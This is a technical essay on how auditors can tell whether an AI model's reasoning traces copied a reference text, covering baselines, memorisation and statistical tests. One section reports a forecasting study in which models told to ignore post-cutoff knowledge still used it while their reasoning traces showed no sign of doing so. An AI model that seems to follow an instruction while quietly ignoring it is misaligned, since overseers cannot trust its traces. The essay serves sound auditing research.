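Shuffling keeps all of the source text's sentences, so it cannot provide a baseline. Even a passage for a different question can overlap with the source. O'Hare made sure that the two questions did not lead the search to the same main entries, but the substitute passage still contained 29% of the key terms on average and 75% in the worst case. Related passages in a specialised collection share a lot of vocabulary. An auditor can reject substitutes that score too high against the real passage, or draw substitutes from a more distant topic.

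All five kinds of passage improved Qwen3.8-27B's answers compared with no passage, as graded from 0 to 5 by another model. Answers written with the retrieved passage scored only 0.15 points higher than those written with a passage for a different question, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.45. The study was too small to establish whether the right passage helps more than another from the same collection.

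Passages may also stop a model from using what it learned in training. Of the correct names that were missing from the passages, the ten models produced 12.1% without a passage but only 0.4% with one. O'Hare did not establish why, and a check by another model confirmed only 71 of the 92 hits made without a passage. If the effect is real, a baseline with an empty slot could contain memorised wording that the model would have left out if given any passage. A baseline with a substitute passage would then score lower. Running both is safest, though neither will help much if the model memorised the passage in training.

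### Why telling the model to ignore the source text is not enough

An auditor could leave the source text in the prompt and tell the model to ignore it. This would keep the two prompts nearly identical, but the model would still have seen the text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on forecasting in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Researchers often evaluate forecasts on past events, whose outcomes the model may have learned in training. Some therefore tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date.

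The study used 477 yes-or-no questions and nine models. Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest after every model's training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They scored each forecast by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups of questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups, ranging from 33% for politics to 91% for business.

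The difficulty of the later questions does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since human forecasters found the two groups almost equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

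Reading the traces would not have revealed the problem. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the traces contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date. Yet these models had a larger gap than the others, both when they reasoned before answering (0.097 against 0.067) and when they answered directly (0.086 against 0.064).

The 52% figure does not apply to copying, because the forecasting models were supposed to ignore something in their memory rather than in the prompt, and the study measured forecast quality rather than overlap. But the study shows that a model can appear to follow an instruction to ignore information while still using it. Peng and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their prompts for hiding the answer reduced word overlap but increased the answer's influence.

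The calibration error could go in either direction. A model told to ignore the pencil solution it was shown may avoid "14 × 12 = 168" and write "fourteen dozen" instead. Its overlap would then be lower than that of a model that had never seen the solution, and a threshold based on it would flag traces that were not copied. If the model copies despite the instruction, the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss copies. The auditor cannot tell which has happened without a proper baseline, which would make the instruction unnecessary.

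### Wrong and unfinished traces

Developers usually keep only traces that reach the right answer. If the auditor filters the baseline arm the same way, its scores rise, because correct traces have more in common with a correct source text. Suppose that 20 of the 100 invented baseline traces from the pencil problem reached the wrong answer: the two with no matching lines, the ten with one, and eight of those with two.

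| Baseline traces | Number | Mean matching lines | Three or more matching lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 2.5 | 63% |
| Correct only | 80 | 2.8 | 79% |

The first row is the fair comparison if the developer kept every trace. If the developer kept only correct traces, any independent traces in the collection are also correct, so the second row is the fair comparison. The auditor can calculate both rows by keeping every baseline trace and marking the wrong ones.

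Filtering also changes which problems remain. A model that sees the answer can produce a correct-looking trace for almost any problem, but without the answer it may fail every attempt at a hard one. If the auditor drops problems that have no correct baseline traces, the baseline will come mostly from easy problems, where independent solutions look most alike. Shrestha and Tessier saw a milder version of this effect when they had two models write traces with the solution in view. They kept only the 4,953 of 10,000 problems on which both models reached the original answer within a length limit, and they warn that this favoured problems the models could solve. An auditor should compare the arms problem by problem, and list a hard problem as having no usable baseline instead of dropping it.

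Unfinished traces cause a similar bias, because models run out of tokens most often when they reason at length. In an early version of O'Hare's test with substitute passages, the model had a limit of 1,536 tokens and gave no answer in 36% to 50% of cases because it used them all on reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a second try at 8,192, the share of cases without an answer fell to between 2% and 5%. The auditor should raise the limit in both arms until few traces hit it, and report how many still do in each arm.

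Even then, the traces in one arm may be much longer than those in the other. Ichihara and colleagues dealt with this by cutting their saved responses at fixed lengths, from 500 to 38,912 tokens, and grading each version again. An auditor can cut the traces in the same way and measure overlap at each length. If the exposed traces score higher at every length, trace length alone does not explain the difference.

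### When the original model is unavailable

If a company has retired the model that wrote the traces, or the dataset does not record which model it was, the auditor has to take the baseline from another model, preferably one of similar size from the same family, with the same thinking mode and prompt. This weakens the comparison considerably, because models differ in how much of a source text they produce unaided. In O'Hare's main test, unaided recall on the same questions ranged from 0.151 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.375 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

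One way to test a replacement model is to give it the source text and check whether its exposed traces score like those in the collection. A mismatch is a good reason to reject the model, but a match is weak evidence in its favour, because models that score alike with the source text can need very different baselines. With the passage in view, O'Hare's ten models all scored between 0.897 and 0.942, although their unaided scores differed by a factor of 2.5.

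Traces that the original model is known to have written without a source text are more useful, even if they concern other problems. The auditor can run each candidate model on those problems and choose the one whose overlap with the reference solutions is closest to the original's. If there are no such traces, the auditor should generate baselines from several plausible models and report the range. Suppose the four-line rule for the pencil problem flags 3% of one model's baseline traces, 5% of another's and 9% of a third's. The cautious choice is to plan for 9% and admit that the original model's rate could have been higher.

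## When the model already knows the source

A model may know a reference solution even when the prompt leaves it out. Many benchmark problems are on the web with their official solutions, and developers train models on much of the web. A model has prompt access to a source text if the text is in its prompt, and training access if the text was in its training data. Leaving the source out of the prompt removes only prompt access, so the model may still recite a published solution in a baseline trace.

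| | Source text in the prompt | Source text withheld from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source text in the training data | The model can copy, recite or derive | The model can recite or derive |
| Source text not in the training data | The model can copy or derive | The model can only derive |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an example of recitation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 40% of a question from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The excerpt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and reached the correct answer, 7. It could not have derived the rest of the question from the opening, although its working looks like ordinary reasoning and some of it may be. Llama3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question.

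*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that practice on similar problems is different from having seen the problem itself. A model that has seen thousands of problems like the pencil problem will write the standard solution in standard words. The resulting overlap with the source belongs in the baseline, because the model would produce it even if it had never seen that particular problem.

### Counterfactuals from copyright theory

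US copyright law has a similar problem. A plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, since the law allows independent creation. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this into a comparison between a model and a "safe" model, trained without access to the work. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work and every output y,

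log₂ [p(y | x) ÷ p_safe(y | x)] ≤ k

This is the stricter of their two main versions, and the other averages over outputs. Under the stricter version, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce something similar to the work. If the safe model matches all four lines of the pencil solution 3% of the time and k is 3, the model can match them at most 24% of the time.

Vyas and colleagues usually expect the safe model's probability of producing a work to shrink exponentially with the work's length, which is reasonable for a novel but not for a pencil problem. Their definition, near access-freeness, also ignores access through the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it, the safe model prints it too, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities stays near 1. The definition therefore isolates the effect of training access, whereas an ordinary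 baseline isolates the effect of prompt access. To exclude both, an auditor would need traces from the safe model with the slot empty.

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, borrows the idea of a clean room from engineers who build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. In his counterfactual, a user works with a model whose training data excludes every work that stems from the protected one, including adaptations. The user may still produce something similar, with probability at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who stays within β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could keep β to about one in a million or one in a billion. The counterpart of β for the four-line rule on the pencil problem is the 3% false positive rate.

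Cohen also proves that a model built with one of Vyas and colleagues' methods can reproduce a training text verbatim from a prompt that contains only the text's ideas. This result matters for an audit because a mathematical problem is much like such a prompt.

To meet either definition for one reference solution, an auditor would have to retrain the model without that solution. Cohen's definition would also require excluding reposts, translations, forum explanations and any synthetic data that another model wrote from the solution. Few auditors could pay for the training, and developers rarely release the data it would require. Vyas and colleagues describe a cheaper method that splits the data in two and trains a model on each half. If a solution occurs in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. One pair of models can serve many solutions, but a popular solution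 will have copies in both halves. Cohen agrees with his critics that it is unrealistic to produce enough deduplicated data to train a large model.

### How much models recite

Without a safe model, an auditor can at least measure how often models recite. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models of the time 3,696 ordinary writing prompts and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the output. On average, 8% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online.

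Some of those strings were stock phrases, so Aerni and colleagues compared the models' texts with texts people had written for the same tasks after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no such overlap, while the models' medians reached 7.5%. Human film reviews were an exception, averaging above 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 contained verbatim copies of older reviews on the same site. The models' overlap was also almost twice as high in news articles about events before their knowledge cutoff as in articles about later events.

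A web search only approximates a search of the training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the complete training corpora of three open models. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, because sentences that were not in the corpora still shared runs of up to 49 tokens with them.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
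|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentence from a similar source | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

These were base models, not trained further as assistants, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to other models. Two more results suggest that long recitations are rare on ordinary prompts. In an audit reported in *Mimir* (2026), outputs from 1,000 ordinary prompts matched only two training documents for 50 tokens or more. When the prompts were instead the openings of training documents, many of the longer matches in two of the four data sources were formulas, code and worked mathematics. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had GPT models write papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones, then compared each with its source and with an unrelated paper. The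 models did not reproduce the published papers.

Wu and colleagues showed models the first part of each well-known mathematical problem and counted how often the models completed the problem exactly. The version of LiveMathBench used here came out after the Qwen models.

| Model and share of the problem shown | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% | 54.6% | 0% | 0% |
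| Llama3.1-8B, 60% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% | 65.8% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, 80% | 17.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The 5% on LiveMathBench probably comes from endings that a model can guess, but the gap on MATH-500 is far too large for guessing to explain. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of the same problem in newer models. On its contamination test for MATH, the collection MATH-500 comes from, Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% and Falcon3-3B-Instruct 70.8%, compared with 14.8% for an older model, Pythia-1.4B.

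Checking whether the model gets the right answer will not reveal recitation. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compared a contaminated model's accuracy on original, paraphrased and reference problems. The model did well on all of them when it could reason in full, so the comparison revealed contamination only when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

### Telling copying from recall

If the prompt and the model's memory hold the same text, a match does not show which one the model used. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) use prompts that contradict what the model remembers. Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but one of their prompts includes a sentence that puts it in the Americas. A model that answers "Americas" has copied from the prompt, and one that answers "Antarctica" has recalled the location from memory. They tested only questions on which the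 models could give either answer, depending on the context.

They then tried to switch the models between copying and recall. They took the average difference in internal activations between prompts where the false name was irrelevant to the question and prompts where it was relevant, and added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model ran. A multiplier of 3 in one direction was enough to induce copying and worked at several places in the prompt. Inducing recall took a multiplier of 30 in the other direction, worked only at the false name, and made the output less fluent. At its best layer, the intervention raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy on one set of questions from near zero to 66%, but a smaller model reached only 25%.

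If reasoning models behave similarly, a source text in the prompt will often displace the remembered one, as O'Hare's passages seemed to do. The evidence is weak because Farahani and colleagues used models with one or two billion parameters and very short answers, and they instructed the models to copy from the context where possible.

An auditor can use the same kind of disagreement without using the activations. Suppose the published pencil solution calls the total T, and the auditor displays a version that calls it K. If a trace uses K, the model probably copied from the prompt, while if it uses T, the model either recited the published solution or chose the obvious letter. Baseline traces show how common each letter is when no solution is displayed. Arbitrary details like this (or planted marker strings) work better than altered numbers, which a model may correct.

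### What recited baselines do to the test

Suppose the model recites the published pencil solution in 10 of 100 baseline attempts, and scores on the other 90 are distributed as before. About 13 traces then match all four lines, instead of 3. An auditor who accepts a 5% false positive rate could previously flag a four-line match, but now even that is too common, so the detector's recall on this problem falls from 80% to zero.

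Copying may still be visible across a group of traces. If 80 of 100 exposed traces match all four lines, compared with 13 of 100 baseline traces, the source text clearly had an effect. But the auditor cannot tell in which of those 80 traces the model would have recited the lines anyway.

The recited traces belong in the baseline if the auditor wants to know what the prompt added, because the model would sometimes have recited the solution without it. If the auditor instead wants to find traces that the model worked out for itself, the recited ones contaminate the baseline.

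Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse this kind of contamination. A conformal test flags an item if very few reference items score as high, using the conformal p-value that the next section explains. If some reference items are themselves outliers, then

false positive rate ≤ α − [n₁ ÷ (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F)

Here α is the target rate, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of clean and contaminating items, and F is the expected share of contaminating items that score at or below the threshold. With 1,000 baseline traces, 50 of them recited, and a target of 2%, about 20 traces score above the threshold. If 10 of those are recited, F is 0.8 and the bound is about 1.05%. The test is then conservative, so it raises fewer false alarms than the auditor allowed and misses more copies.

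The result requires F to be below 1 − α, which means recited traces must exceed the threshold more often than the target rate. They usually will if the model recites the source text itself. If it recites a different published solution, they may all score low, which would make the threshold too lenient. With 50 such traces among the 1,000, the bound rises only to 2.1%, but with 500 it reaches 4%. The result also assumes that independent exposed traces score like the clean baseline traces.

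The loss of power can be large. In tests on six image collections, with 5% contamination in the reference set and a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.4%. A clean reference set would have almost doubled the share of outliers that the test caught.

### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to use problems newer than the model. Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, so that no published solution can exist. But new competition problems are few, and random arithmetic is unlike most of what models reason about. An auditor can't replace the problems in an existing collection, and a threshold set on new problems applies to old ones only if independent solutions overlap with their references to the same degree in both sets.

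An auditor can separate recall from copying by rewording the source text before displaying it and scoring traces against the reworded version. A solution recited from memory will then match the published wording better than the displayed wording. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, a minimal rewording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reduced the contamination score to zero for every model. That shows the models could no longer draw on memorized wording, though they may still have remembered the method. Rewording cannot repair an existing collection, because the auditor has to generate new exposed traces. It also leaves the numbers 168 and 21 unchanged.

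Another option is to check whether the model can continue the source unaided. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the start of a text and checks whether its output exactly matches the rest, called the suffix. Matching a short suffix is weak evidence. Barmina and colleagues cite a study in which a model reproduced 10-token suffixes from unseen texts about a quarter as often as those from its training data, but almost never reproduced unseen 50-token suffixes. Even the full pencil solution is too short for a convincing test.

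A model's failure to reproduce a source's continuation is also weak evidence that it hasn't seen the source. Barmina and colleagues gave their models the openings of documents from the models' own training data, and the models produced the true next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. The auditor should therefore draw many continuations, and also run the test on new solutions to see how often it succeeds by chance.

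For a few open models, the auditor can search the training data directly. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts exact copies of a sentence with a public index that takes about 30 milliseconds per query. The search misses copies with a different line break or quotation mark, so the count is a minimum. Finding no copies does not rule out recitation. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) trained models on damaged versions of a text, none of which shared a long run with the original, and the models could still complete the original word for word.

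The last remedy is to remove recited baselines, but deleting the highest scores is a mistake. On the pencil problem, this would delete all 13 four-line matches, including the 3 that the model derived. The estimated false positive rate of the four-line rule would then be zero instead of the true 3%. In Bashari and colleagues' image tests, deleting the top 5% of scores raised the false positive rate to 3.6%, against a target of 1%. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring items and removing only the confirmed outliers recovered most of the lost power and kept the rate at 0.8%.

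Those experiments had reliable labels, but a person reading a four-line pencil solution cannot tell whether the model recited or derived it, unless the solution repeats something like a misprint or a problem number from the published version. It is safer to remove whole problems, chosen by the continuation check rather than the overlap scores. The auditor should also drop the exposed traces for those problems, so that both arms still cover the same set. The remaining problems will be more obscure than the full collection, so the measured rates may not hold for the famous ones.

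## Turning baseline traces into a null distribution

Once the auditor has baseline traces for a problem, the simplest test is to rank an exposed trace's score among theirs. An exposed trace that outscores 99 of 100 baseline traces is more suspicious than one that outscores 40, whatever the units of the score.

### Ranking one trace

For a problem with n baseline traces, the rank p-value is

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at or above the observed score) ÷ (n + 1)

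Statisticians also call this a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which low scores are suspicious.

The formula follows from symmetry. If the source text had no effect, the exposed trace is just another baseline trace, and each of the n + 1 traces is equally likely to hold any rank. The chance that the exposed trace is among the top k is therefore k/(n + 1). Without ties, it is among the top k exactly when at most k − 1 baseline traces outscore it, which is when p is at most k/(n + 1). An independent trace therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Ties can only make the test more conservative, because the formula counts an equal baseline score as higher.

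On the pencil problem, three of the 100 invented baseline traces matched all four lines of the reference solution. Trace A also matched all four, so its p-value is (1 + 3)/101, or about 0.04. An exposed trace with three matching lines would get (1 + 63)/101, or 0.63.

The 1 in the numerator counts the exposed trace itself. Without it, a trace that scored higher than every baseline trace would get p = 0. That would imply that an independent trace could never score so high, which no finite number of baseline traces can establish.

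The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(n + 1). With 19 baseline traces, it is 1/20, or 0.05, even if the exposed trace reproduces the whole source text and no baseline trace shares a word with that text. Reaching p = 0.01 takes 99 baseline traces, and reaching p = 0.001 takes 999. On the pencil problem, however, about 3% of independent traces get the top score, so p for a perfect match will settle near 0.03 no matter how many baseline traces the auditor draws.

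The symmetry argument requires the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the traces would not change the joint probability of their scores. Traces from the same model, prompt and settings meet this condition. It fails if one arm has a longer token limit or keeps only correct traces, or if the source text has side effects, such as a tidier style. A small p-value is evidence that the exposed trace differs from the baseline traces, but one of these differences may be the cause instead of copying.

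Choosing which trace to test after seeing the scores also breaks exchangeability. Suppose an auditor has five independent exposed traces on one problem and tests only the highest-scoring one. Under the null hypothesis, its score will exceed all 19 baseline scores with probability 5/24, or 21%, instead of 5%.

### Pooling across problems

Drawing 999 baseline traces for each of 1,000 problems would require nearly a million traces. Drawing about 20 per problem and pooling their scores requires fewer, since 50 problems then supply 1,000 scores. But pooling raw scores mixes problems on which independent traces overlap a lot with problems on which they hardly overlap.

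Suppose that five of the 50 problems are easy and 45 are hard, and that coverage on each problem follows a bell curve. The auditor wants a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline traces in the pool | 100 | 900 |
| Mean coverage | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Independent traces flagged with raw scores | 50% | 0% |
| Independent traces flagged with standardised scores | 5% | 5% |

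The top 5% of the raw pool is 50 traces, all from easy problems, so the cut-off is about 0.60. The detector flags 5% of independent traces overall, but it flags half of the independent traces on easy problems. It would also miss a copied trace on a hard problem that scored 0.50, even though that score is six standard deviations above the problem's mean.

Standardising puts the problems on a common scale:

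z = (score − mean of the problem's baseline scores) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

The auditor then calculates the rank p-value from the pooled z-scores. In this example the 5% cut-off is z = 1.64, which is a coverage of 0.76 on the easy problems and 0.28 on the hard ones. The copied trace that scored 0.50 now has z = 6.

The auditor must standardise exposed and baseline traces in the same way. An exposed trace never contributes to the mean and standard deviation used to standardise it, but a baseline trace does unless the auditor leaves it out. Suppose five baseline traces on a problem score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.60. If all five contribute, the trace scoring 0.60 has z = 1.8, because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation. If only the other four contribute, it has z = 14.3.

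With five traces, a trace that contributes to its own mean and standard deviation can't have a z-score above 1.79, while an exposed trace's z-score has no such limit. The auditor would then compare exposed traces with an artificially narrow pool and flag too many of them. For a closer match, the auditor can also drop one baseline trace at random before standardising each exposed trace, so that every z-score uses the same number of traces.

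The example also shows how unstable z-scores are with so few traces. Twenty traces per problem give a much steadier estimate of the standard deviation. If all the baseline traces on a problem have the same score, the standard deviation is zero and z is undefined, so the auditor should set a minimum standard deviation and apply it to every problem.

Score distributions can still differ in shape between problems after standardising. The invented pencil scores have a mean of 2.52 matching lines and a standard deviation of 0.79, so a perfect match has a z-score of 1.9. If the cut-off from the pool is 2.5, the detector can never flag a copy on that problem.

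The auditor can group the baseline traces by length and by difficulty, which the share of correct baseline attempts roughly measures, and check that the cut-off flags about the same share of each group. An overall rate of 5% could hide rates of 1% for short traces and 9% for long ones. Giving each group its own baseline pool corrects this, but smaller pools cannot produce such small p-values. The share flagged also varies by chance, especially in small groups. In a group of 200 independent traces, a 5% cut-off should flag about 10, but anything from 4 to 16 is unremarkable. The range is wider if many of the traces come from the same few problems.

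For the same reason, 1,000 traces from 50 problems provide less information about the null distribution than one trace from each of 1,000 problems. At p = 0.001, the result depends on the most extreme trace in the pool, which may come from an unusual problem.

### Average guarantees and the set in hand

At most 5% of independent traces will have p ≤ 0.05, averaged over all the sets of baseline traces the auditor could have drawn. The rate for a particular set can be higher.

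Suppose many auditors each draw 19 baseline traces for the same problem and flag any exposed trace that scores higher than all of them. Averaged over the auditors, the false positive rate is 5%. But an auditor whose 19 traces all score low will have a low cut-off, and will flag too many traces for as long as they use that set. The rate exceeds 10% if none of the 19 traces falls in the top 10% of the null distribution. This has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, so about one auditor in seven has more than twice the nominal rate. An auditor who draws 999 traces and requires p = 0.001 has the same 13.5% chance of a true rate above 0.2%.

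Bates and colleagues give the general result that, if scores have no ties and the calibration items are independent, the true rate for one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down and α is the nominal rate. Its relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends on nα, which is about the number of baseline traces above the cut-off. With 1,600 calibration items and a nominal rate of 10%, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%. At a nominal rate of 1%, only 16 items lie above the cut-off, and the true rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

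An auditor who wants a guarantee for a particular calibration set can use larger, corrected p-values. Bates and colleagues construct several kinds, which are valid for that set with a probability the auditor chooses. With 1,000 baseline scores and a probability of 90%, one correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. It also raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so a strict cut-off misses some copied traces it would otherwise have flagged. Pooled traces from a few problems are not independent, so even the corrected p-values are somewhat too small for them.

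Using one baseline set for many exposed traces also makes their p-values dependent. If the baseline traces happen to score low, all the p-values are too small. This matters if the auditor combines them to test whether a collection contains any copying. Fisher's method, a common choice, adds up −2 log p over all items and compares the total with the distribution expected from independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show that in large samples, with three times as many tested items as calibration items, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the chance of a false alarm is at least 71.7%. They also derive a correction for Fisher's method.

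### A formula for the longest match

For the longest common substring, there is a formula that needs no baseline traces. Barros, Liao and Rousseau (2018), in *On the Shortest Distance Between Orbits and the Longest Common Substring Problem*, prove that for two independent sequences of length n from the same source, the longest shared run grows like

longest match ≈ 2 log n ÷ H₂

The logarithm is natural. H₂ is the Rényi entropy rate, which measures how quickly exact coincidences become rare as strings get longer. To find it, take every possible string of k tokens, square its probability and add up the squares. The sum is the chance that two independent strings of k tokens are identical. It shrinks roughly like e^(−kH₂), so

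H₂ = limit of −(1/k) × log Σ P(string)² as k grows

If the source draws each token independently, H₂ is −log q, where q is the probability that two random tokens are the same. Predictable text has a low H₂, so its chance matches are longer.

The proof in *Matching strings in encoded sequences* (Coutinho, Lambert and Rousseau, 2019) shows where the formula comes from. Two texts of length n have about n² pairs of starting positions. For each pair, the k tokens starting at those positions all match with probability about e^(−kH₂), so the expected number of matches of length k is about n² × e^(−kH₂). This falls to 1 when k = 2 log n ÷ H₂, and longer matches soon become unlikely.

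Barros and colleagues illustrate the problem with two strands of DNA, each 20 letters long, whose longest shared run is four letters. If the four letters of DNA are equally likely, q is 1/4 and H₂ is 1.39. The formula gives 2 × 3.00 ÷ 1.39, or 4.3, which is close to the actual four even though the theorem is about very long sequences.

Suppose two texts have 1,000 tokens each, and two random tokens agree 1% of the time. H₂ is then 4.6, and the formula gives a longest match of three tokens. In real prose, each token depends on those before it, which lowers H₂. If H₂ were 1, the formula would give about 14 tokens. Length has little effect, since doubling both texts adds 0.3 tokens in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

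Coutinho and colleagues extend the law to pairs of sequences that have gone through the same transformation, under conditions on the source and the transformation. This is relevant to normalisation, which can replace different symbols with one. Such merging makes coincidences more common, so H₂ falls. Merging the DNA letters into two equally likely pairs halves H₂ and doubles the predicted match length to 8.6 letters. An auditor who uses the formula must therefore estimate H₂ from the normalised text.

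But the law holds only for independent sequences, and two texts about the same problem are not independent. The 18-token pencil solution and the 22-token baseline trace have at most 18 × 22 = 396 pairs of starting positions. If each pair of tokens matched independently with probability 1%, the expected number of six-token matches would be 396 × 0.01⁶, or about four in ten billion. Yet both texts contain "14 × 12 = 168 pencils", because both solve a problem about 14 boxes of 12 pencils. An auditor using the formula would be almost certain that the model had copied the solution, which it had never seen.

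Estimating H₂ separately for each problem doesn't solve this, because the theorem covers long sequences in which distant parts are nearly independent. A short solution has a few almost inevitable tokens, and its last line depends on its first. The formula is more useful for ruling out a match as evidence of copying when it is no longer than what two unrelated texts would share by chance.

### Unrelated passages as a null

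Some researchers build the null distribution from unrelated texts, which are easier to obtain than new traces. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to memorise five novels and compared three defences intended to stop it from reproducing them. To detect paraphrase, they measured the embedding similarity between each answer and the relevant passage. They built their null distribution by comparing 500 passages from these novels with 500 from five other books.

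The similarities had a mean of about 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.095. Alshehyari and colleagues set the cut-off 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.625, because 0.1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. On the calibration data, the false positive rate was up to 0.4%, four times the nominal rate. The simplest explanation is that the similarities do not follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. A rank p-value would avoid this assumption, since it counts the scores above the cut-off.

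A more serious problem is that unrelated passages may be too easy a test. A passage from *Dracula* and one from *Alice in Wonderland* have different characters, settings and events, but the answers under test described scenes from the same novel as the passage. Someone who knew *Dracula* only from a plot summary would also mention Jonathan Harker, the count and the castle. The relevant false positive rate is the share of such answers that score above 0.625, and comparing unrelated passages cannot measure it.

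The cut-off also seems to have missed many risky answers. It flagged 10 of 200 answers (5%) from the model without a defence, whereas at least two of three human raters saw a copyright risk in 48% of a sample of 50 such answers. Alshehyari and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity score cannot distinguish a harmless summary from a detailed retelling of the plot. A null made of independent summaries would probably raise the cut-off, which would reduce false alarms but let even more detailed retellings through.

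On the pencil problem, unrelated texts would clearly be too easy a baseline. A ROUGE-L cut-off just above the apple solution's 0.44 would flag the independent pencil trace, which scores 0.75, as copied.

### Nominal and realised error rates

Examiners who look for copying between candidates have tested their methods on a harder null distribution. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2018) compares eight statistical indices on 12 nationwide school exams in Colombia. Each index counts the questions on which two pupils chose the same option and compares this count with the number expected by chance, given a model of how likely each pupil was to choose each option.

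To measure false alarms, Romero and colleagues paired pupils who had taken the same exam in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. They tested 100,000 pairs with each index set to a nominal rate of one false alarm per 1,000. The actual rates ranged from 0.23 to 2.59 per 1,000. On one mathematics exam, one index flagged 0.23 pairs per 1,000 and another flagged 2.20. Because the exam was the same, this nearly tenfold difference came from how the indices calculate chance agreement and set their cut-offs. Romero and colleagues rejected three indices with too many false alarms before comparing how well the rest detected copying.

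Pairs of pupils from different rooms are a better null than unrelated passages because the pupils answered the same questions. But pupils in the same room generally come from the same school, and Romero and colleagues warn that a similar education can produce similar answers without copying. Pairs from different rooms have less of their education in common, so the realised false-positive rate among classmates could be higher than the rate estimated from those pairs. Baseline traces avoid this problem because they come from the same model.

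Watermark tests show another source of error: repetition within a text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that software can later identify that output. In the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the preceding tokens determine a "green list" of tokens that the model is made more likely to choose at each step. The detector counts green tokens and calculates how unlikely that count would be in text without the watermark.

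The calculation treats each token as a separate chance event. But the detector scores a repeated phrase the same way each time, so if the phrase occurs ten times, one coincidence counts as ten. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of a 256-token text without a watermark that received a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because of repeated tokens.

Wang and Li (2026) measured the effect on human-written texts in *ByteMark*, using a watermark that works on bytes instead of tokens. Repetition was most common in their Chinese and German texts.

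| Text | Nominal rate | Every repeat counted | Each repeat counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.28% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| German | 2.28% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Chinese | 0.135% | 1.31% | 0.08% |
| German | 0.135% | 0.63% | 0.08% |

The error is larger at stricter cut-offs. For the Chinese texts, the realised rate was about twice a nominal rate of 2.28% but nearly ten times a nominal rate of 0.135%. A detector whose realised rate is close to nominal at 5% can therefore be far off at 0.1%.

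Counting each repeated item once largely corrects the problem. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that without this correction, the detector needed a cut-off above the theoretical 3.09 standard deviations to keep to its nominal rate, but with it, a cut-off of about 3.09 was enough. Removing repeats also did not substantially weaken detection in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), where they made up 15% to 20% of the data.

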